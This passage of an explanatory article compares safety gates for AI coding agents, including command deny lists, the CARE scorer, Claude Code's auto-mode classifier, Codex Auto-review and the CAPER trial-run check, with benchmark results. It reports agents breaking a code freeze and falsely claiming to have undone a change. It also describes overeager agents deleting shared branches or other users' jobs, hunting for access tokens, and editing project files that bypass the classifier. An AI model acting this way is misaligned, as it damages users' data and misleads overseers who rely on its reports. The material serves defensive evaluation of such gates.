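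Lemkin repeated his instructions to Replit's agent many times, so a lost instruction is a less likely explanation there. In either case, a freeze enforced by the database's permissions would still have applied.

Finally, an agent can give a false account of what it has done. Older automation often failed silently, like GitLab's backup program, whose error emails never arrived, but an agent may confidently report that everything is fine. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68%, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and made false statements about it in 11%. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 86 failures as deception and 53 as fabrication, using both terms to describe the agents' text without making any claim about intent.

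In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reversed the change and that a file comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there.

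## Rules that match the text of a command

The code freeze at Replit was only an instruction, and the agent violated it. A text rule, which matches a command's wording against patterns, is harder to violate because the harness applies it whether or not the model follows its instructions.

### Patterns and decisions

In Claude Code, each rule pairs a pattern with a decision to allow the command, ask the user, or deny it. An asterisk stands for any text, so a rule that denies `git push *` blocks commands that begin with `git push`, which sends a programmer's changes to a shared repository. The pattern `ls *` matches `ls data`, which lists a directory, but not `lsof`, a different program. Without the space, `ls*` matches both.

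According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies the strictest rule when several match. A user who denies `aws *`, which covers everything the AWS command-line program can do, cannot make an exception for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is in storage. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, does the same. This is safer, but a broad ban also blocks a program's harmless uses.

One line can contain several commands. For example, `npm test && git push` runs a project's tests and, if they pass, sends the changes. Claude Code splits such a line and checks each part. It blocks the whole line if any part matches a deny rule, and runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed.

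Claude Code also has a built-in list of programs that it treats as read-only and normally runs without asking. One is `find`, the file-searching program used in Kyoto University's backup script. Because `find` can also delete the files it finds, Claude Code checks the command's options and, in manual mode, prompts the user if they include deletion. It also prompts when it cannot fully interpret a command.

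Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules for shell commands in six harnesses:

| Harness | Default rules | Size of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Not public |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 lines |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 lines |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 lines |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 lines |
| Cursor | None | None |

The number of rules is a poor measure of protection, because rules can allow commands as well as block them. Cursor's users could add only rules that allow commands. The amount of code per rule suggests that much of the code interprets commands rather than comparing them with patterns.

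### CARE, a scored system

A simple list treats each pattern separately. CARE, a gate described in a 2026 paper of the same name by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, instead adds up several kinds of evidence, so features that would not justify a block separately can do so together. It receives the command and enough information about the file system to work out which files the command names, but not the user's request or the conversation.

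CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, without running it. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Class:** how risky this type of command usually is, with extra points for certain options.
- **Path:** how sensitive the named files are. Reading system settings in `/etc/` scores 0.10, and changing them scores 0.70. Ordinary files in the project folder score 0 either way.
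- **Pattern:** whether the command matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns. Most come from two public catalogues, one of attackers' techniques and one of ordinary programs that attackers misuse. The researchers wrote 16 themselves and gave those less weight.
- **Structure:** whether the command is built in a suspicious way, such as feeding one program's output to a shell to run as commands.

The class score starts from a list of about 250 program names, sorted into nine risk classes:

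| Risk class | Starting score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Writes local files | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Transfers data over a network | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
| Runs other commands | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
| Writes to sensitive places | 0.70 | Writing to `/etc/` or `/boot/` |
| Changes privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Sets something to run later | 0.80 | `crontab`, `systemctl` |
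| Exhausts the machine's resources | 0.85 | A program that endlessly copies itself |
| Destroys data | 1.00 | `rm -rf /`, `mkfs` |

CARE combines the four scores as follows:

total = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more. No single score can add more than 0.3, so an immediate block needs at least two kinds of evidence.

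Totals in between are borderline. CARE blocks a borderline command if a single piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a change to a protected system file, any access to a file of passwords or keys, or a close match with a catalogued attack. It sends the remaining borderline commands to a language model, along with their totals and the rules they matched, and instructs the model to block a command if uncertain.

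A program not on the list gets a class score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total. CARE therefore allows an unfamiliar program unless something else about the command looks risky. This is probably necessary, since most projects have their own scripts and nearly all of them are harmless, but it means CARE would usually allow a script with a serious bug.

The path score has a similar gap. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 42% involved harm outside the project. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the project, where CARE usually gives a path score of zero.

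### Two commands scored by hand

The command `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a project's `build` folder to another machine, and `rm -rf /var/log/*` deletes a machine's system logs.

| Evidence | Weight | Copying the folder | Deleting the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Path | 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pattern | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Structure | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
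| **Total** | | **0.345** | **0.885** |

The copying command scores 0.12 for its class and 0.225 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines. Its total is just below the threshold for an immediate block, and no single piece of evidence is strong enough to block it, so CARE consults the language model. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model allowed the command. But `rsync` can overwrite existing files at the destination, and neither CARE nor the model had information about the contents of `/data/`.

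CARE blocks the log deletion without querying the model. Liu and colleagues scored a version with a suspicious structure at 0.975, including 0.09 for the structure. Their general tables use slightly different scores and would give the plain command 0.81, which is still high enough for CARE to block it. CARE would also block the command on a test machine with a full disk, where the user might have good reason to delete the logs.

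### How well CARE performed

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands. It blocked 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (a false negative rate of 24%) and 3 of the 329 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.9%). A simple list of 22 patterns blocked 38 of the dangerous commands and none of the harmless ones. CARE took 2.3 milliseconds per command on average, which would hardly delay an agent.

Making CARE stricter would have blocked many more harmless commands. In the version without the language model, lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 76% to 97%, but it would also have raised the false positive rate from 1.8% to 23%.

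Most of the dangerous commands came from collections of simulated attacks, so the headline figures are weak evidence about accidents. Liu and colleagues classed only 26 of the dangerous commands as destructive. CARE blocked 23 of these, and the simple list blocked 13. The test also labelled each command dangerous or harmless regardless of where it might run, so it could not show whether CARE can tell when the same command is dangerous in one place and safe in another.

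The false positive rate rose to 8–13% on three other test sets. The harmless commands in those sets came from a pool that included some chosen for their alarming words, such as one that deletes temporary files.

Liu and colleagues apply the main results to a hypothetical 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous. CARE would stop 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and about 90 harmless ones. With the false positive rates from the other test sets, it would stop roughly 800 to 1,300 harmless commands.

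The language model reviewer had mixed results. In the main test, it reviewed 23 commands and allowed three, all harmless uses of `rsync`. This reduced false positives from six to three, too small a change to be statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 600 commands in response to harmful requests and ran them in an isolated environment. With no gate, 75% of the commands succeeded. With CARE's fixed rules alone, 37% succeeded, but when the language model reviewed borderline cases, 53% did. The researchers suggest that the model may have allowed so many because it had written the commands itself.

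### One developer's guard

Little has been published about how text rules perform in everyday work. One exception is *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), which studies the author's own repository of notes on job applications, language study and personal administration. Three AI agent tools edited the repository, and a script compared each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns.

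In 74 logged Claude Code sessions, the script blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a directory and everything in it. It also blocked all four forced pushes, which overwrite the history in a shared repository and can discard other people's work.

The script also blocked a harmless documentation edit because the command quoted a forbidden command, and the same thing happened again weeks later. A command such as `git commit -m "Explain the ban on rm -rf"` only records a change with a description, but a rule that matches `rm -rf` anywhere in the text will block it. Parsing a command's structure, as CARE does, can help a gate distinguish text that will run from text that is only quoted.

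The study covers only one person, one repository and 23 commands of the two kinds, and it does not report which of the 19 deletions would have done harm. The six that the script let through may have been safe or dangerous, so the figures give neither a false negative rate nor a false positive rate.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also recreated an earlier incident in which an agent erased unsaved notes with `git reset --hard`. In six attempts, three with the script and three without it, a newer model saved the notes and never tried the command. Six attempts are too few to show that the rule is unnecessary, but a rule written after one incident may keep blocking harmless commands after models stop making the original mistake.

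### The same text with different effects

The main problem with rules that match a command's text is that the same text can have different effects. For example, CARE would have given the deletions on GitLab's two servers the same score, no matter how its weights were set.

The problem is worse when a command runs other code. Programmers often type `make clean` to remove files left over from building a program, but the command does whatever the project's own instructions list under `clean`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent comparison on tasks where the danger was hidden in such code. Of these tasks, 69.6% ended in harm with CARE and 71.6% with no gate.

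Different text can also have the same effect. Engineers and agents have destroyed production data with `rm`, with `terraform destroy` and with a request to a hosting company. A list that covers only one of these won't block the others, so whoever writes it has to anticipate every kind of destructive action.

Lists of forbidden commands have repeatedly proved incomplete. Anthropic warns that a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary. Zhong and colleagues found that filters that judged a command's text rather than its effects were a cause in 52 of their 290 reports.

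### Whether to ban commands at all

After its 2017 outage, GitLab explained why it was working on recovery and clearer server names rather than restricting commands. Replacing `rm` with a safer version would have protected its engineers only from accidentally deleting an important directory, not from disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

GitLab was right that a good backup protects against more kinds of loss than any list of blocked commands. But backups can fail, as GitLab's own had, so a rule that prevents even one kind of loss is useful if it has almost no downside.

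A rule blocks little useful work when the command it matches is almost never safe to run. Hardly anyone, for example, has a good reason to run `rm -rf /`, which attempts to delete every file on a machine. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes such rules as "guardrails against accidents" rather than protection against a malicious program. The instructor's own settings allow shell commands by default but forbid about 20 "classic disasters", including deleting the home directory and formatting a disk. The instructor also keeps copies of all important work elsewhere, reviews the agent's changes, and advises students not to start with such loose settings. Used this way, a short list of forbidden commands supplements the recovery measures that GitLab wanted.

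The simple list in Liu and colleagues' test offers some support for this approach. It caught half of the 26 destructive commands, blocked none of the 329 harmless ones, and took about a hundredth of a millisecond per command. The exact share it would catch is uncertain because the test included so few destructive commands.

Anthropic kept a rule of this kind even in the Claude Code mode that skips other permission prompts. Claude Code still prompted the user before deleting the home directory or the whole file system, a check that Anthropic called a "circuit breaker" against mistakes by the model. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection had deleted a home directory by mistake. Anthropic says users can now turn off this prompt in that mode, but any deny rules they have written still apply.

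Forced pushes are also on the instructor's list, but the case for banning them is weaker. Programmers often use them to tidy up a branch that nobody else is working on, and the command can look the same when it would erase a colleague's work.

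## Classifiers that read the request and the actions

A session classifier reads the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, which can help it tell a harmless forced push from a harmful one. It can allow a risky command that the user asked for and block the same command when the agent chose it without being asked. The best-documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

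Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which auto mode checks each tool call. The harness first applies the user's text rules. If none matches, it allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for a few protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

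Each classifier review adds a delay. Anthropic lets edits in the project skip it because users can review them through Git or a similar program. But the user's review may come too late if another program acts on the file first, as a background job did with Zalando's misspelled configuration.

Allow rules could leave a larger gap in the classifier's coverage. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered every command, or any program in a language such as Python, and so allowed almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for `npm test`. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a narrow rule can still let through a destructive option that the user did not foresee. Users can prevent this with a setting that suspends all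 their shell allow rules, but they then wait for more reviews.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a project file of standing instructions. The harness removes everything the agent wrote to the user and all the results of its tool calls. If an agent runs a command to list a company's databases and then deletes one, the classifier receives both commands but not the list.

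Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because a file or web page could contain an attacker's instructions. Without this text, the classifier often cannot tell where an action's target came from. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the agent may have found it in a query or made it up.

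When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and the agent's own account influences the decision. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false positives.

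Later versions give the classifier a little more information about the state of the system. The harness's check for unrecorded work before `git reset --hard` now also covers commands such as `rm -rf`. In a command such as `rm -rf "$dir"`, the value of `dir` may have come from the output of an earlier command. Anthropic now tells the classifier to block such a deletion if the conversation it sees does not set the variable. The agent can then retry with the actual path written out, which the classifier can check.

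### How the classifier reads the user's permission

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which Claude misbehaved as an agent. Anthropic adapted several of them to show what auto mode should block:

| Situation | What the agent did | Why auto mode should block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Tried to delete every branch in the shared repository that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer |
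| The user asked it to cancel "my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | The job could belong to someone else |
| A login error interrupted a task | Searched settings and files for other access tokens | The tokens could be for a different task |
| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post the script on an outside code-sharing service | The user may consider the script confidential |

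In each case, the action was related to something the user wanted. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action itself, and its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised.

The March 2026 version came with more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- **Weakening security**, such as switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
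- **Trusting something without good reason**, such as running code from an unfamiliar repository.
- **Bypassing review or affecting other people**, such as releasing software to production or changing jobs the agent did not create.

The list has since grown to include `terraform destroy` and deleting anything that stores data, unless the agent created it or the user named it.

Most of these rules do not apply if the user explicitly asked for the action. The user must name both the destructive operation and its target. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. A few rules, including the one against sending confidential data outside, apply even if the user asks for the action.

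Organisations can add their own rules in ordinary prose. One of Anthropic's examples allows releases to a staging environment because it is separate from production and resets every night. A text rule could allow the same command, but a prose rule also gives the classifier the reason, which may help it judge cases the rule does not mention.

Users can also restrict the agent during a session. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the review has happened. But the harness can drop the restriction when it summarises a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

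### Two stages, and what happens after a block

The March version reviewed an action in up to two stages. The classifier first gave a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second stage ran only if that answer was to block. In it, the classifier reasoned step by step about the same information before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely ran.

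The session continues after a block, and the agent gets an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the harness goes back to asking the user. In March, the harness ended the session at that point if nobody was there to ask. Anthropic has since changed this, so the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

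If the agent can continue after a block, a false positive usually wastes only one attempt. Users can also open a list of recent blocks and let the agent retry an action. In most sessions, though, the agent and the user now see only the words "Blocked by classifier" and have to work out the reason themselves.

Anthropic describes some actions the classifier blocked during the company's own use. In one long session, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. These cases show the kind of harm the classifier can prevent, but not how often it does so. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, reports at least one block in about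 10% of sessions but doesn't say how many blocks were correct.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

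The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives but more than doubled the misses. With both stages, the classifier blocked roughly 40 of the 10,000 calls and missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions.

The false positive rate is fairly precise for Anthropic's own employees, though other companies' work may differ. The false negative rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 overeager actions. If those were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval for the share the classifier misses would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

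The 52 actions were not a random sample, which adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. Someone had noticed every one of them, and actions that nobody notices may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the sample to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on new cases.

The results also describe an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. It now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, with more rules and more information, and in most sessions it scores an action's severity instead of writing an explanation. Its current error rates could be higher or lower than the March figures.

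### Misjudged consent

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user's instruction was "Clean up the PR" (pull request), which does not mention a forced push. In another, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

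The results for the two stages fit this explanation. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, so about 60% of the final misses were actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage then cleared. Reasoning about the user's wishes removes many false alarms, but it also gives the classifier more chances to find something that looks like permission.

Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but every change it found made the classifier worse overall. A more capable model might do better, though sometimes the conversation doesn't show what the user wants. For example, a user who asks for old branches to be cleaned up may want the shared ones deleted too, and the only way to be sure is to ask.

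Clearer requests also change what agents try to do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code two versions of each task, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it. In one task, a casual request to tidy a folder led Claude Code to delete every file, including the only copy of some production passwords.

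This 17.1% is unrelated to the classifier's 17%, because the researchers switched off the approval gates to study the agents themselves. Removing the statement also raised the rate for other agents and models, by 12 to 17 percentage points. OpenHands, an agent that tends to ask before continuing, took overeager actions in at most 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A user who states the limits of a task therefore probably makes the agent less likely to cross them and gives the classifier a clearer statement to judge against.

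### The classifier and the paid testers

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the classifier with the 1,053 paid testers who had each seen one planted dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other counts follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
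| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this setting, if the harness had required approval from both the classifier and a typical tester, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The setting favoured the classifier, partly because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and each replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, so the tester had probably not asked for anything that resembled permission. If so, the classifier's main weakness hardly mattered. For the same reason, the fall in its miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August is not good evidence that it had improved.

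The study shows that the classifier's performance held steady in long sessions while the testers' declined. It supports replacing a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts with the classifier, but it did not test a reviewer who reads them carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production, and in March it described the move from careful manual approval to auto mode as arguably a step backwards.

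### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at actual use in May and June 2026. It had a language model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. For each session, the model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

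Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is more realistic than the tester study, but it does not show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes, and Anthropic does not report checking its grades against those of human graders.

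The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how many sessions Anthropic flagged in each mode, which it does not report. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode could look slightly worse. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much.

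### A test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode and found a false negative rate of 81%. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting branches and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they identified the target, how much the action could affect, and whether it concerned development or production.

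For each request, the researchers listed which targets the user had authorised and which the agent had to leave alone. In one task, the agent was supposed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not the similarly named `job-dev-4812-s`. Claude Code then carried out the tasks in a simulated environment, and a language model compared each of its 253 changes with the list. The published percentages imply these results:

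| Route | Unauthorised changes | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70%) |
| **Total** | **142** | **115 (81%)** |

Even a perfect classifier would have left a false negative rate of 36%, because it would never have received the 51 edits. The simulation kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and agents often edited those records directly when they could not find the usual command for a task. The problem was worst in tasks about stored files, where 92.9% of unauthorised changes went through.

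How common this is outside the test depends on where a system keeps its state. An agent usually cannot cancel a job on a company's cluster by editing a file on a laptop, but many teams keep descriptions of their cloud systems in project files that another program later acts on.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it was sometimes too strict as well as too lenient. It was more likely to flag a command that deleted several branches than one that deleted a single wrong branch, though the mix of tasks may explain part of this. Ji and colleagues suggest that it treated a command's breadth as a sign of danger instead of checking whether the user had authorised the specific target. Often it could not have checked, because the harness had removed the command output that showed who owned a job or branch.

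When the stakes were higher, the classifier mostly blocked more actions of every kind. Its false positive rate was 34.8% in production tasks, compared with 9.2% in development, yet it still let through 74.7% of the unauthorised changes to production. The false positive rates may be somewhat inflated because agents often retried a blocked command, and each retry counted as another false positive.

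The gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% is far too large to be due to chance. It arises partly because the first figure includes edits that skip the classifier, while the second appears to cover only actions that reach it. Those edits account for the difference between 81% and 70%. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the limits of the user's permission unclear, which is the classifier's known weakness, whereas people had recognised Anthropic's 52 cases as going too far. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary use.

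The test is still relevant to ordinary use because people make vague requests. Anthropic's log includes a case in which an agent guessed which job to cancel, and Anthropic lists this as something auto mode should block. In the job-cancellation tasks, 53.1% of the unauthorised changes went through.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the test, and its August announcement does not mention it. Some rules it has added since then address similar mistakes, such as changes to a shared cluster that reach beyond the job the user named. The classifier still does not check most edits in the project folder, or the code inside a script that the agent runs but did not write. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with a different classifier model and found that 62.7% of tasks with harm hidden in such code went wrong.

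### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar gate called Auto-review. The agent normally works in a sandbox, where it can run commands and edit files in the project folder but cannot use the network or change files elsewhere. To do anything outside those limits, it must ask for permission, and a second AI agent decides in place of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
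| What it reviews | Most shell commands, and changes outside the project | Only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
| Results of tool calls | Removed, with a few exceptions | Included where relevant |
| Can look things up itself | No, though the harness checks Git's status for it | Yes, but rarely does |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, it ends the current turn |

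OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer with much more information than Anthropic's. If Codex has listed the owners of several jobs, the reviewer may be able to read that list before it allows a cancellation. It can also read tool results and the agent's own explanations, the latter of which Anthropic removed after finding that they hurt performance. The companies used different models and tests, so their results don't show which choice is better.

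The sandbox keeps the number of reviews low. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

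The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false positive rate would be 0.9%. But users sometimes approve dangerous commands, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations and weakened security. It missed 9.7% of them. This is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic's figure comes from 52 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Artificial examples may also be easier to recognise than real ones.

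The 9.7% also leaves out anything Codex does inside the sandbox. Codex can normally change files in the project folder, so it can delete a user's only copy of a file there without any review. Most of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied took place in the project folder.

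## Checks on effects and protections in the system itself

An effects check tries a command out before deciding whether to allow it, while a text rule or session classifier has to decide without knowing what the command will do. Trying commands out works well for files on one machine, but databases and other remote systems need their own protections. Most of these work the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sends the command.

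### How CAPER tries out a command

Wu and colleagues use two projects to show why a command's effects matter. In both, the user asks the agent to clean up and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, `clean` deletes only the `build` folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the whole Git history.

Their effects check, CAPER, handles each shell command as follows:

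1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what each process does, while holding back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of the effects.
4. A language model reads the user's request, the session so far, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the command.
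5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If not, CAPER discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and tells the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, so nothing can change between the check and the action, as it did in the DynamoDB outage.

The report lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted, any attempts to connect to other machines, and any passwords or keys that were read. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. The median report in one test was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full recording. One command ran a script called `check-deps.py`, which was supposed to check the other software a project depends on. CAPER blocked the command because the report listed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers.

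The model can often detect harm from the report without information about its cause. In another task, the user asked for a database migration (a change to how the database is organised), but the command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. CAPER blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

The model took about three seconds to judge a typical command. If it allowed the command, the snapshot and recording added about half a second. Gating a whole task this way raised its cost from $0.006 to $0.019. Most of the increase came from the model, since the task cost $0.017 with the same model but without the report.

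### The comparison with other gates

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The larger set came from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 716 tasks in small software projects. In some, a file contains an attacker's instructions. In others, the request is reasonable but the agent could choose a dangerous way to carry it out, such as resetting a whole database to fix one part. The rest have a warning in the project's files, such as a note that a database is in production. A run counts as harmful if the agent does something on the task's list of dangerous actions or leaves the project in a harmful state. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only shell commands.

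They built the other set, YoloFS-Ext, to test hidden side effects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task also has a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Gate | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
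|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

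The last two columns cover YoloFS-Ext only. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models built to check whether text or a proposed action is safe. YoloFS stages file changes for the user to review and does not block commands.

The fairest comparison is between the two gates in Claude Code, because both were tested with the same agent model and used the same model to make their decisions. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER cut the harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. However, neither model was Anthropic's, so the auto mode figures do not measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

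Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's automatic scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, CAPER still had the lower rate, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

The choice of model affected how often the agent caused harm on SABER more than any gate did. With no gate, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for one using the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. In Hu and colleagues' original tests of 13 models, even the best model caused harm in more than 54% of tasks.

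### Dangerous commands and their safe twins

A gate that cannot distinguish harmful commands from their safe twins will block roughly the same share, *p*, of both. It then misses 1 − *p* of the harmful commands and wrongly blocks *p* of the safe ones, so its two error rates add up to roughly 100% however strict it is. The totals for the five gates that had no evidence of effects were very close to 100%. Auto mode, for example, blocked 3.9% of each group. CAPER's two error rates add up to at most 17%.

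Making a gate stricter can reduce harm, but it can also block safe actions. When Wu and colleagues gave CAPER's model the whole session but no report of effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They also had a model predict the effects by reading the command and the files it refers to. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the gate still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the model could not read. The trial run was the only source of evidence that reduced both harm and the blocking of safe twins.

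The effects report worked even better without the user's request. Given only the command and the report, the model allowed harm in 1.0% of the tasks and blocked none of the twins. Adding the full session raised the harm rate to 7.8%, perhaps because the model wrongly treated something in the request as permission, as in most of the misses by Anthropic's classifier. But the harm in YoloFS-Ext always affects a file unrelated to the request. In ordinary work, users often do want files deleted, and a gate could not detect that without the request.

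An agent can still finish a task after a block. With CAPER, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext, compared with 17.6% with no gate, because it could use the reason for the block to find another way to do the task. In one case, a deployment tool would have overwritten a source file, so the agent copied the files itself.

### Harm that CAPER still let through

CAPER did best on SABER's tasks about tampering with code, where it cut the share that ended in harm from 16.7% to 2.6%, and about leaking information, where the share fell from 27.2% to 4.3%. Its results were weaker for the kinds of harm that most incident reports describe. Of the tasks about destroying data, 14.3% ended in harm with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. Of the tasks about destroying file systems, 10.6% ended in harm with CAPER and 8.5% with CARE.

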